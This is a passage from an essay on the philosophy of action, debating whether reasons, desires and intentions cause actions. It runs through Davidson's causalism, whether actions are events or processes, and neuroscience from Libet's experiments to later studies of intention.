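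John Hyman and others think this isn't enough, because a fact can guide someone only if she knows it. Suppose Mary wrote down the wrong date for her mother's birthday and her phone also shows the wrong date, so that the two errors cancel out. She calls her mother because she correctly believes that today is her mother's birthday, but only luck connects her call with that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dustin Locke's objection that a man driving through a district full of fake barns may steer towards the one real barn, guided by the fact that it is a barn, though on the usual view he doesn't know that it is one.

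### Settling the question whether to phone

Hieronymi proposes an account that accommodates both the facts and Davidson's challenge. She thinks a reason is a consideration that bears, or that someone takes to bear, on a question. Mary faces the question of whether to phone her mother. She takes the birthday to settle it, comes to intend to phone in settling it, and carries out the intention. The fact that she did all this explains the call, and it remains a fact even if the birthday is actually tomorrow.

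Hieronymi thinks this fills a gap in Davidson's theory. A belief and a desire might cause a movement even though the agent never treated what she believed as a reason for anything, as happens in deviant causal chains. Hieronymi includes Mary's treating the birthday as a reason in the explanation, but leaves open whether the explanation is causal.

Hieronymi's account implies that, of Mary's two reasons, the birthday settled her question and the car didn't. This correctly locates the difference between them. But Mary had both in mind, and a causalist will ask what it is for one of them to settle the question. Hieronymi admits that she doesn't analyse settling, and that some will think she has analysed acting for reasons without explaining it. She offers her account as a form for more ambitious theories to fill in, and a causal theory could be one of them.

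### Causes without laws about motives

The lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had another objection to treating motives as causes. They said that ordinary causal claims imply generalisations, but explanations by motives don't. When we say that Mary phoned because of the birthday, we don't imply that she will phone every year.

Davidson agrees that there is no strict law about birthdays and phone calls, and doubts that anyone could refine our rough generalisations into one. But he thinks a causal claim implies only that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. Suppose a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13, and it is hardly more promising to look for one relating hurricanes to catastrophes.

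In "Mental Events" he builds a theory of mind and body on this idea, which he calls anomalous monism. It rests on three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which we can predict and explain mental events.

Davidson's claims look inconsistent. If Mary's noticing the date causes her fingers to move, a strict law must cover the two events, yet there are no strict laws about noticing. Davidson answers that the law covers the noticing under a different description. Strict laws belong to physics, so the noticing must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. The theory is a monism because every mental event is a physical event, and it is anomalous, or lawless, because no strict law connects the mental descriptions with the physical ones.

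To support the third premise, Davidson compares beliefs with lengths. We can't assign lengths to things unless "longer than" is transitive: if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Similarly, we can't assign beliefs and wants to a person unless they fit together fairly rationally. Physical descriptions don't have to meet any such standard of rationality, so he expects no exact match between mental and physical vocabulary. He concedes that he can't prove this. He assumes the second premise without argument, and Anscombe rejected it because she thought one event could cause another without any law. If she was right, Hart and Honoré's objection fails even without anomalous monism.

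### Does it matter that Mary wanted to please her mother?

Ted Honderich raised a problem for the theory in 1982. Green pears on a scale move the pointer because of their weight, not their colour. If all strict laws are physical, then Mary's noticing the date moves her fingers because of that event's physical properties. The fact that it was a thought about her mother's birthday seems to matter no more than the pears' colour.

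The charge is serious because it turns Davidson's own challenge against him. He complained that his opponents couldn't explain the "because" in "She phoned because it was her mother's birthday". He can say that an event that was a thought about the birthday caused the call, but he still has to show that its being that thought made any difference to its causing the call.

In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, and that it makes no sense to say they do so *as* mental or *as* physical. He also relied on the supervenience of the mental on the physical, which means that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If Mary's thought had been different, it would have been physically different too, and might have had different effects. Fitz and Gumm (2010), in *Anomalous Monism*, name Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim as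 his most notable critics. Kim objected that this kind of supervenience is too weak. A car's shadow can't change shape unless the car or the light changes, but the shadow doesn't steer the car. Fodor thought that laws with exceptions were enough to make mental properties causally relevant. One plausible law of this kind is that, other things being equal, people who want to please someone do what they think will please her.

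Kim's exclusion argument, which he developed in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and elsewhere, threatens any theory on which mental states depend on the brain without being identical with brain states. For Mary's wish to please her mother, it goes as follows:

1. The wish depends on a state of her brain but isn't identical with it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so the movement of her fingers has one, which we may take to be that brain state.
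3. Nothing has two sufficient causes, unless it is overdetermined, as when two snipers' bullets kill a man at the same moment.
4. Our movements aren't regularly overdetermined like that.
5. So the wish doesn't cause the movement.

Davidson identifies mental events with physical ones, so he can deny that there are two competing events. But he doesn't identify mental properties with physical properties, so the argument still raises the question of which properties are responsible for an event's effects.

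One response is to identify the wish with the brain state. Kim himself thought that we could reduce beliefs and desires, but not the felt quality of experience, to the physical states that play their causal roles. But then two people who both want to please their mothers may have less in common than we thought if their brains work differently.

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo rejects the idea that the wish and the brain state compete as causes. He imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, but its redness is still relevant, and is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, Mary would still have phoned if her wish had involved slightly different neurons. Yablo's reply is strong if a brain state is a way of having a wish,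 as being scarlet is a way of being red, though this is less obvious for wishes than for colours.

Others argue that Mary's wish to please her mother was a cause of her phoning. If something had removed the wish, and her brain had changed accordingly, she wouldn't have phoned. On Woodward's account of causation, this supports their claim. It would be unfair to demand that we remove the wish and leave her brain exactly as it was, since that is impossible. I find this argument more convincing than Kim's principle that one sufficient cause excludes another. But it relies on counterfactuals very like those that Löhrer and Sehon offer in place of causes. A causalist who uses this argument can hardly object to theirs just because they are counterfactuals, and has to show why an action's dependence on a wish is causal when its dependence on a goal is not.

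## Are actions events?

The dispute over whether Mary's wish caused her phone call assumes that the call is an event, the kind of thing that other events cause. Davidson supported this assumption with an argument from adverbs, which has greatly influenced how linguists analyse verbs. It is less clear whether the argument shows that *actions* are events, and whether they are affects what a desire could cause.

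### The argument from adverbs

In a 1967 paper, "The Logical Form of Action Sentences", Davidson considers a man called Jones who butters toast in an odd place. In a shortened form of the example:

1. Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight.
2. Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom.
3. Jones buttered the toast.

If the first sentence is true, so is the second, and if the second is true, so is the third. We can see this without knowing anything about toast, so the form of the sentences ought to account for it. But the usual way of putting them into logical notation treats "buttered" as a different predicate each time. It relates two things in the third sentence, Jones and the toast, but three in the second and four in the first. These predicates then have no more in common than "buttered" and "kicked" do, so we can't use the notation to infer one sentence from another.

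Anthony Kenny, who first drew attention to the problem, considered the idea that the third sentence is short for "Jones buttered the toast somewhere at some time". But someone can always add "with a knife", or "by holding it between the toes of his left foot", so we can't be sure how many blanks to leave for such details. Davidson, like Kenny, rejects the idea, though he admits he has no conclusive argument against it.

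Davidson's own solution gives the verb one extra place, for an event. The first sentence becomes:

∃x (Buttered(Jones, the toast, x) & In(the bathroom, x) & At(midnight, x))

In words, there is an x such that x was a buttering of the toast by Jones, x was in the bathroom, and x was at midnight. Each adverbial phrase adds a separate statement about the same event, so if the whole sentence is true, it stays true when we drop any of these statements. The sentence means that there was at least one such buttering, without naming a particular one, so it is still true if Jones buttered the toast twice.

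Some adverbs don't fit this pattern. An action is intentional only under some descriptions, so "intentionally" can't state a property of the event. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, who was his mother, but he didn't intentionally marry his mother. "Slowly" doesn't fit either. If Susan swims the Channel in fifteen hours, the same event is a slow crossing but a fast swim. Davidson never found a satisfactory treatment of such adverbs, but he took some comfort in the fact that adjectives raise the same problem, since a short basketball player can be a tall man.

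The argument works just as well for sentences that don't mention an agent, since "The volcano erupted at dawn" implies "The volcano erupted". So it supports the view that there are events, and that sentences about actions imply their existence. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, object that these events needn't be the actions themselves. When Jones butters the toast, the toast becomes buttered, which is also an event that takes place in the bathroom at midnight. Perhaps the sentences are about results of this kind. This reading is less convincing for "with a knife", which seems to describe how Jones produced the result.

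Davidson also argues that if you see a man fall, and later find out that he did it on purpose, you won't take back your claim that you saw an event. Alvarez and Hyman agree that the fall you saw was an event. But they say that falling happens to a person, and that what the man did on purpose was make or let himself fall. Seeing the fall doesn't settle whether his making himself fall was also an event.

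### One action or several?

Suppose a gunman shoots a banker on Monday and the banker dies on Tuesday. For Davidson, the shooting and the killing are one action, just as Mary's flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are. He argues for this with the case of a queen who pours poison into a king's ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing more to do: "She has done her work; it only remains for the poison to do its." To kill someone is to do something that causes his death, and the queen did that when she moved her hand. We mention the death when we call the event a killing, but the death is not part of that event, just as Annette is not part of the man we describe as Annette's father.

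In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman counts actions by the properties that people exemplify in acting. Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, so Mary performed at least two actions, and so did the gunman.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for counting a man's moving his hands and his poisoning people as two actions. The man pumped poisoned water to a house, and moving his hands caused the poisoning of the inhabitants. If moving his hands *was* his poisoning them, then it seems that moving his hands caused itself, which is absurd. But "the poisoning of the inhabitants" can mean either what the man did or what happened to the inhabitants. The movement of his hands caused what happened to them, and Davidson never said that those two were identical. The argument is much weaker once we separate these meanings.

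Goldman's way of counting also produces more actions. If the man pumped water at noon while smiling, he exemplified the properties of pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling, so he performed three pumpings. Goldman also cannot say that the man's pumping was the same event as his pumping at noon, although the argument from adverbs requires one event to fit both descriptions. Anscombe complained that this is like taking the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* to be two men.

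One intermediate position counts actions by the capacities that people exercise, as David Charles thinks Aristotle would have done. Moving one's hands and moving them quickly would then be one action, while poisoning a household would be another. But this helps only if we can count capacities without first counting actions.

### When did the gunman kill the banker?

If the gunman's killing of the banker was the same event as the shooting, it was already over on Monday evening, when the banker was still alive.

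Davidson raised a similar puzzle in 1969, about someone who poisons a spaceship's water tank on earth and so kills a traveller who drinks from it on Mars. At first he accepted the conclusion that the killing happened before the death. He suggested that this sounds odd because we don't usually call an act a killing until someone has died, even though it may have been one all along.

In 1985 he gave a better answer, using the example of Arthur, who puts a time bomb on an aeroplane. "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" means that Arthur was the agent of one event, which caused a second, the aeroplane's destruction. The question "When did Arthur destroy it?" has no single answer because it is about both events. Likewise, the gunman acted on Monday and the banker died on Tuesday, and there is no further event to date. The death changes what we can truly say about Monday's action but doesn't change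 the action. Similarly, if a man dies before his first grandchild is born, the birth makes him a grandfather without doing anything to him.

Davidson treats questions about place in the same way. Thomas and Humphries fought on an Irish ship, and Humphries went overboard and was lost. An Irish court convicted Thomas of manslaughter. His lawyer argued that the court had no jurisdiction, because the death was part of the crime and hadn't happened on the ship. Thomas lost his appeal, and Davidson thinks the decision was right because all of Thomas's actions took place on board.

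Counting the shooting and the killing as two actions doesn't solve the puzzle, because we must still say when the killing happened. If the gunman killed the banker on Monday, the killing still comes before the death. If he killed him on Tuesday, he may have been asleep or dead at the time. Other philosophers take the killing to be a longer event that includes both the shooting and the death. This fits our saying that it took the gunman a day to kill the banker, but it implies that the gunman was still killing him even while asleep.

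Davidson's later answer is the best of these. But it works because it separates the two events, and it would work equally well if the gunman's killing the banker were not an event at all. Alvarez and Hyman, who think it is not an event, hold that shooting someone and killing him are not normally the same action, and that we can often date actions only imprecisely.

### Moving a finger, and a finger's moving

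Hornsby's *Actions* (1980) emphasizes an ambiguity in the word "movement". The verb "move" can take an object, as in "Mary moved her finger", or not, as in "Mary's finger moved". So "a movement of Mary's finger" can mean her moving it or just its moving. Her finger can move without her moving it, for instance when it twitches.

Alvarez and Hyman think this ambiguity has led some philosophers to conclude that people cause their own actions. Mary causes her finger's moving, which is the *result* of her action. But her action can also be called a movement of her finger, so she seems to cause her action as well. If every action were an event that the agent caused, and causing it were another action, the agent would have to cause that action too, and so on without end.

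On their own account, Mary's action is her causing of the finger's moving, and this causing is not an event. When a ball hits a window and breaks it, the ball's hitting the glass is an event and so is the glass's breaking, but we don't usually count the first event's causing the second as a third event.

One might object that people see actions happen and give them dates. Alvarez and Hyman concede that nobody would balk at calling Edward VIII's abdication one of the political events of 1936. They say that we don't need to separate actions from events in ordinary speech, although we do in a theory of action.

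Davidson would ask how a person can cause anything except by way of some event. He takes "The agent caused the victim's death" to be short for "Something the agent did caused the victim's death". Alvarez and Hyman reply that the second sentence could equally well be short for the first. Neither claim about abbreviation settles the dispute, which depends on whether we can explain a person's causing something in terms of one event's causing another. Davidson's analysis assumes that we can.

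### Crossing a street and never having crossed it

If Mary turns back partway across a street, she was crossing it but never crossed it. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, after the imperfective form of the verb ("was crossing"), which presents something as under way. Verbs like "stroll" don't give rise to the paradox. If Mary was strolling when she turned back, then she has strolled, because a stroll has no end point that she has to reach.

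The paradox is a problem for Davidson's analysis. If "Mary crossed the street" means that there was a crossing of the street by Mary, "Mary was crossing the street" must mean something else, since it can be true even if she never got across. Yet if she was crossing the street in the rain, it follows that she was crossing the street. So the argument from adverbs applies here too, and there must be something for "in the rain" to describe. Defenders of events can reply that some crossings are unfinished events. Others say that what was under way was a process.

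Process theorists also point out that while Mary is crossing the street she can speed up, begin to limp, or stop and go on. Her finished crossing can't change in these ways, because it is over. A defender of events may answer that the finished crossing had a slow half and a fast half, much as a road can be narrow at one end and wide at the other. But the road doesn't get wider as time passes, whereas Mary changed the speed of something that was already going on. Process theorists think this also explains how people guide their actions, since Mary can adjust what she is still doing but not a finished event.

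These philosophers disagree about what a process is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Helen Steward takes processes to be particulars (individual items like events or people) and thinks that a process and an event can be the same thing at different times. Charles also argued for this in 2018, though in 2015 he had treated process and event as distinct. Rowland Stout and Hornsby keep the two distinct and deny that processes are particulars.

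Hornsby (2012), in *Actions and Activity*, compares activity with stuff such as beer. Beer in the fridge may be in six bottles or in a puddle, but "There is beer in the fridge" doesn't refer to a bottle or a puddle. She applies this to one of Davidson's examples, in which Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna at 2 a.m. Davidson takes this to mean that a stroll was going on then. But Sebastian would have been strolling at 2 a.m. on any of countless possible strolls, some longer than others. So "Sebastian was strolling at 2 a.m." doesn't seem to be about any particular stroll. Hornsby allows that whenever someone strolls, there may be an event that is an instance of strolling. She therefore accepts activity in addition to events, and still counts a stroll as an event, made up of activity as a puddle is made up of beer.

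### What would the desire cause?

The simplest option for causalists is to identify Mary's action with her finger's moving, which is then what her desire for light causes.

But to move a finger is to make it move, and if Mary's moving her finger is just the finger's moving, it is hard to see how she makes it move. Davidson himself says that doing something that causes one's finger to move *is* moving one's finger. If so, Mary's moving her finger causes the finger's moving, so they can't be the same event. Some actions also involve no movement of the body. Someone can bring down a government by abstaining in a vote, as Alvarez (2013) points out in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*. Davidson wanted "bodily movement" to cover standing still, but that is far from the term's ordinary meaning.

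Causalists could instead say that the desire causes Mary's moving her finger, which then causes the finger's moving. In 1980 Hornsby held a view of this kind and accepted that actions take place inside the body, before anything visible happens. By 2012 she saw this as a problem because it seems to make actions invisible. She now says that there is only one event, made up of activity, and that Mary is causing her finger to move for as long as it lasts. A gust of wind lifting someone's arm is a fundamentally different sort of event from the person raising it, even though we may describe both as the arm's going up. On this view, saying that a desire merely set the finger moving would leave out Mary's part in it.

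If Alvarez and Hyman are right that actions are not events, Mary's desire can't cause her action by event causation, though it can still cause the action's result, her finger's moving. Mary and her desire would then both be causes of the movement, and causalists would have to explain how these causes are related. They might say that Mary's causing the movement consists in her desire's causing it. Causalists don't have to believe that actions are events. Kent Bach, whom Alvarez and Hyman cite, denies that they are but still analyses action in terms of causal relations between events.

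If actions are processes, a desire must do more than start them. When Mary is halfway across the street, she is there because she wants to reach the other side, even though she hasn't finished crossing and may never finish. Her desire must therefore explain the process under way. Since she can slow down or turn back at any moment, her intention more plausibly sustains and adjusts the process than merely starts it. (Michael Thompson instead explains what she is doing now by the larger action in progress, without such an inner cause.) Causalists can accept that intentions sustain processes if processes are particulars. But if Hornsby is right that they are not, Davidson's causal relation doesn't apply to them.

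Hornsby separated two theses in Davidson's 1963 paper, and only the second depends on whether actions are events. The first, that reasons explanations are causal, can be true whether Mary's crossing the street is an event, a process or a causing, as long as her reason made a causal difference to what she did. Alvarez formulates the second, that reasons are causes, as a thesis on which the action caused is an event, a movement of the body. In that form, it is false if actions are not events. Davidson's proposal that a strict physical law covers both a mental cause and the action it produces would also fail, since the law could cover at most the action's result.

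Causalists can fall back on the claim that mental states cause the body to move. This may well be true, and it explains why Mary's finger moved, but they still need to explain what made this her moving it. They could say that her action is her desire's causing her finger to move. But then the desire is part of the action, so by Hume's requirement that cause and effect be distinct, it can't also cause the action.

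## Do desires, intentions and decisions cause movements?

Causalists who say that mental states cause the body to move face a problem about timing. For example, Mary has wanted to please her mother for years, and she has known since breakfast that today is her mother's birthday. She picks up the phone at six in the evening. Her want and her belief are states that lasted all afternoon while her hand lay still, so it is hard to see how they could cause it to start moving at six.

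### What happened at six o'clock?

Davidson answered in 1963 that the onset of a state is an event, even though the state itself is not. For example, you may start wanting to eat a melon when you see one. Similarly, a driver signals when he notices his turn coming up. Davidson thought that people who found no mental event to cause an action had missed events like this noticing because they were looking for something like a stab or a qualm.

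This works well for the driver, but Mary noticed the date some ten hours before she phoned. If she had quarrelled with her mother at noon and lost all wish to please her, she would still have noticed the date at breakfast, but she wouldn't have phoned. The call depends on her *still* wanting to please her mother at six, which is a continuing state rather than an onset.

Perhaps, then, Mary's want is a standing cause that something else triggers. Davidson also compared reasons to the structural defect that makes a bridge collapse. The defect may have been there for years, and we may not know what triggered the collapse, but we are sure that something did. For Mary, the trigger might be the clock striking six. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), draws a related distinction between triggering causes, which explain why something happens now, and structuring causes, which explain why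 the trigger has the effect it has. The clock striking explains why Mary moved at six, and her want explains why it made her phone her mother rather than put the kettle on.

This is more plausible, but it changes the theory. The event that sets her hand moving is now her hearing a clock, not her reason or even the onset of her reason. Her want is still a cause in the sense that a defect is, but some philosophers doubt that this is the sense causalists need.

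Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), gave one reason to doubt that desires, intentions and decisions cause movements. A glass breaks because a stone hits it and because it is brittle. The stone's hitting it is an event, but its brittleness is not another event. Ryle thought that we explain a man's boasting by his vanity just as we explain the glass's breaking by its brittleness. According to *Ryle on motives and dispositions* (2014), he regarded such dispositional concepts as central to understanding the mind and behaviour.

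In *The Ontology of Mind* (1997), Helen Steward goes further and argues that it is a serious mistake to treat states as particular things resembling events. An individual event, such as Mary's phone call, has many features we don't mention when we pick it out. The call may have been expensive, or have woken the baby. But "Mary's wanting to please her mother" doesn't seem to pick out a thing with further features like these. It only restates the sentence "Mary wants to please her mother" as a noun phrase. Steward thinks philosophers then wrongly infer that because the want is causally relevant to the call, it must itself have been a cause, like a link in a chain.

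A causalist can reply that the want is a state of Mary's brain, and that this state surely has features we don't mention. But the same question arises about that state. Neurons are particular things, but their *being* connected in a certain way may be just a fact about them.

Mary's want can still help explain what she does. White (2018), in *Mental Causation and the Metaphysics of Action*, holds that acting intentionally involves causation, but that the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" don't refer to items that stand in causal relations to movements. She quotes Jaegwon Kim, who says that psychology is possible only if mental phenomena can be indispensable links in causal chains leading to behaviour. White thinks psychology needs only that what people think and want causally explains what they do. Something can causally explain an event without being a link in a causal chain, as a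 bridge's weakness can explain its collapse. Steward and White seem to be right about long-standing wants, but their case is weaker for the driver, because his noticing the turn is clearly an event.

### Why wanting isn't enough

An intention might be a better candidate than a want for the cause of a movement. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending is a distinct state of mind, not some combination of desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with someone who wants clean teeth and believes he must go to the dentist to get them, but won't set off until he intends to go.

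Suppose Mary wants to play basketball this afternoon. She also wants other things, such as to finish her novel, and she may act on one of those desires instead. If she *intends* to play, she has settled the matter and will play unless something comes up. In Bratman's terms, intentions control conduct, while desires only influence it. In the meantime, her intention also leads her to work out how to get to the court, turn down an invitation that would clash, and not reopen the question without some reason to. She can rationally want to be at the court at three and also want to be at the cinema at three, but it would be irrational to intend both while believing that she can't do both.

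Intentions can also settle a question when desires are evenly balanced. If two bookshops are equally good and equally near, Mary doesn't want to go to one more than the other, but she can still pick one and go. Neil Sinhababu has defended the older view that beliefs and desires are enough, and someone who holds it could say that in picking a shop Mary comes to want to go there more. But then "wanting more" settles the question, which is the role Bratman gives to intending.

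Bratman thinks we can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. He imagines an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying in each to hit a target with a missile. The man knows he can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and shut down if he is about to do so. He tries for both anyway and hits the first, seemingly intentionally. If he had intended to hit it, he would for the same reason have intended to hit the other, and it is irrational to have two intentions that you know you can't carry out together. But his strategy is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the man intended something else, perhaps to try for each target. So a causal theory can't simply require every intentional action to be caused by an intention to do exactly that.

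None of this identifies an event that triggers the movement. Intending is a state, just as wanting is, and Mary may have intended since Monday to play basketball on Friday. Causalists therefore add a *proximal* intention, their term for an intention to do something now. Acquiring one is an event, and we call that event a decision when Mary brings it about herself.

### Deciding to decide

Ryle thought that no mental event could make an action voluntary. He attacked the theory that a movement is voluntary because an act of will, or volition, causes it. He asked whether the volition is itself voluntary. If it is, it needs an earlier volition to cause it, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. Ryle also pointed out that people never report their volitions, such as how many they performed in a morning or how difficult they were.

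Volitionists reply that the regress objection begs the question. They introduced volitions to explain why *bodily* movements are actions, and they say that volitions are actions by their own nature, so they need no further volitions to make them actions. This stops the regress, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory takes for granted what seemed to need explaining, which is what it is for someone to exercise control. It is also hard to find a place in the brain for volitions if they are uncaused, as these philosophers hold.

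Causalists have a similar problem. If an intention is what makes something an action, and Mary's deciding to phone is an action, it seems she must first have intended to decide to phone. But if she already intended that, she had hardly anything left to decide.

Alfred Mele answers that Mary intended to settle the *question* whether to phone. That intention explains why she thinks about it and makes up her mind, and she can have it without favouring either answer. Her act is then intentional under the description "settling whether to phone" but not under "deciding to phone", so, oddly, she decides unintentionally to phone her mother. Joshua Shepherd avoids this result by treating her decision as the last part of her deliberation, so that it is intentional because deliberating is. Hieronymi thinks that we control our decisions by revising our view of what is worth doing, which is not how we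 control our arms.

Mele's answer would still lead to a regress if Mary had to *decide* to settle the question. But he holds that we acquire many intentions without deciding anything. When he unlocks his office door in the morning, he intends to unlock it, but he has nothing to decide because he is in no doubt about it. This answers Ryle, since the causalist no longer traces every action to an earlier mental act. It also means that decisions can't be the general answer to the problem about timing, because most movements don't involve a decision.

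### A face at the window

Sometimes an event in the mind plainly produces a movement. You think you see a face at the window, and it makes you jump. Anscombe calls what you saw a *mental cause*. She means whatever someone would mention if asked what led up to his action, thought or feeling on that occasion, such as a sight, a sound or an image that came into his head. A knock at the door also counts if the person hears it, so a mental cause need not be a mental event. Mental causes are special because we know their effects on us without observation, as when you know that the face made you jump without having to work it out from evidence.

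Mental causes produce feelings too. In one of Anscombe's examples, a child asks his nurse about a piece of red cloth on the stairs. She presumably says it is a bit of satin, but he hears "a bit of Satan" and is terrified. The nurse's remark causes his fright, but he is frightened of the cloth. Anscombe wants a similar distinction for actions, since what a person acts for may differ from what prompted him to act.

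Speaks, in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004), gives a case in which a mental cause of an action isn't the person's reason for it. An image of a book comes into someone's mind, reminds him that he has left it at home, and makes him turn back. Conversely, a desire for apples may be why someone goes to the cupboard, though no conscious episode of wanting apples caused her to go.

Anscombe thought mental causality unimportant in itself, and wanted only to distinguish it from motives and intentions, since she held that a motive is not a cause. But she admitted that the line between a reason and a mental cause isn't always sharp. If someone says he put a thing down "because he told me to", we may not be able to say which he has given. He has given a cause if he dropped the thing in fright at a shout, and a reason if he thought about the order and obeyed, but many cases lie between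 these.

Speaks points out that Anscombe's examples show less than people often think. They show that some reasons are not mental causes in her narrow sense, but reasons could still be causes of some other kind. A causalist can accept her examples and say that Mary's want is a less noticeable sort of cause than the face at the window.

### Getting out of bed

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes lying in bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. He tells himself that he must get up, but his resolve fades each time he seems about to do it. Then his mind wanders to the coming day, he forgets the warmth and the cold, and it occurs to him that he must not lie there any longer. He finds that he has got up without any struggle or decision.

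In *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, Keil (2001) asks what closes the gap between an intention and the movement that carries it out. Practical reasoning leads from desires to intentions, and ordinary physical causation leads from the movement of an arm to the water coming out of a pump. But any mental state or event we put immediately before the movement, whether a desire, a volition or an intention to act at once, could have occurred without the movement. The person might have changed his mind at the last moment, or his nerves might have failed.

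Thomas Hobbes avoided this problem by defining the will as the last appetite before the action. If no action follows, what came before was a mere inclination, not the will. Keil thinks this leaves causalists with a dilemma. If they identify the cause by its content, as an intention to get up now, the person may have that intention and still not get up. If they identify it as whatever event immediately causes the getting up, the getting up follows by definition, and they have explained nothing.

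Keil's solution is to deny that causes guarantee their effects. He thinks this is as true of physics as of the mind, because something can always prevent one event from leading to another. So he rejects Davidson's principle about strict laws and relies instead on a version of Lewis's counterfactual account. On this account, my wish to catch the early train, or the onset of that wish, can cause me to get up even though I had the same wish on another morning and stayed in bed. We can establish that the wish or its onset was a cause only afterwards, when there is an action to explain.

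Keil also thinks we should stop looking for a last impulse that triggers the action. That impulse would have to come after the deliberation and before the action had begun at all. But if the action immediately follows the deliberation, only a point in time lies between them, and nothing can happen at a point in time because changes take time. The fading of James's thoughts about the cold helps explain why he got up when he did, but Keil doesn't count it as a cause, because the absence of an obstacle is not an event.

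Keil argues convincingly that causes needn't guarantee their effects. His reading of James is less convincing, because James's thought that he must stop lying there is an event, and James says that it immediately produced its effects. The only difficulty is that James had thought much the same a few minutes earlier and hadn't got up, which on Keil's own view is no objection to the thought's being the cause. Keil concedes to Kim that someone must still say what makes the counterfactuals true, but he doesn't attempt it. His account also has trouble with back-up causes, since it drops the chains of dependence that Lewis used to deal with them. If a neighbour's alarm would have got James up a second later, his getting up may not have depended on the thought, even if the thought caused it.

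### Timing the urge to move

In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that the decision to move comes too late to start the movement. They asked a few students to flex a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, 40 times in a series, without planning when. The students watched a spot of light circling a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. Electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements.

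When the students hadn't planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They estimated that they felt the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet corrected this to about 150, because they had judged a touch on the skin to come about 50 milliseconds earlier than it did. The brain seemed to have begun preparing the movement at least a third of a second before the student was aware of wanting to make it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, though he thought there was still time to veto them.

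The conclusion doesn't follow from the timing. If a brain process produces the urge and the urge produces the movement, the urge is still a cause of the movement. Mele adds that the early part of the readiness potential may accompany something that leads up to an intention, rather than the intention itself. The students had also formed a relevant intention long before, when they agreed to flex their wrists from time to time, so an urge to flex now is only a small part of what explains why they flexed at all.

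The reported times are also doubtful. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played people a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds after they pressed a button. The later the tone came, the later people said they had decided to press. So people seem to work out the time of their decision partly from what happens after it.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene then offered a different explanation of the readiness potential itself, in a paper of 2012. They supposed that activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and that a movement begins when the activity crosses a threshold. In their model, the activity *x* changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

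Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which the activity leaks away, and *ξ* is random noise scaled by *c*. The push alone brings the activity close to the threshold but not over it, so the noise determines when the person moves. Experimenters measure the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. Since movements begin when the noise happens to raise the activity to the threshold, the average shows a slow rise, even if nobody had decided anything when the rise began.

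To test this, they interrupted people doing Libet's task with a click at unpredictable times, and asked them to press a button as fast as they could when they heard it. If the activity was already high, the response should be quick. As predicted, the fastest responses followed a slow negative drift that began before the click. The drift can't have been preparation for the response, because nobody knew that the click was coming. On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, which is close to the time at which people report the urge. The experiment doesn't show that every readiness potential arises like this, but it means that Libet can't assume the action starts when the rise does.

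Flexing a wrist for no reason is also unusual, and it resembles Bratman's choice between equally good bookshops more than it resembles Mary's decision whether to phone. In 2019, Uri Maoz and his colleagues compared the two sorts of choice by asking 18 people to choose between pairs of charities, pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some blocks of trials, the charity they chose had a chance of receiving a real donation of $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever button they pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared in the arbitrary choices but was absent or greatly reduced in the choices that mattered.

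That makes it risky to generalise from Libet's task to actions people do for reasons. The brain may still have prepared something before the deliberate choices, since scalp electrodes miss a great deal of brain activity.

A 2025 study by Jean-Paul Noel and his colleagues comes closer to separating the steps in the sequence. They studied one man with paralysed limbs who had an implant in his motor cortex. A computer read his intention to move from the implant and moved his hand by stimulating the muscles, so the researchers could manipulate the intention, the movement and its effect separately. They found activity in the motor cortex that accompanied the intention and tracked when he felt it. This supports the view that intending to move now is an event in the brain that can be dated. However, the evidence comes from a single patient. It also concerns only the intention to move a hand at that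 moment, so we can infer little from it about Mary's wanting to please her mother.

### Changing people's intentions

Another way to test whether intentions affect behaviour is to change them and see what people do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran collected 47 such experiments in a 2006 meta-analysis. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group, the treatment strengthened people's intentions to do something, such as exercise, and the researchers later measured whether they did it. Effects are given as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the treatments had a medium-to-large effect on intentions (*d* = 0.66) and a small-to-medium effect on behaviour (*d* = 0.36).

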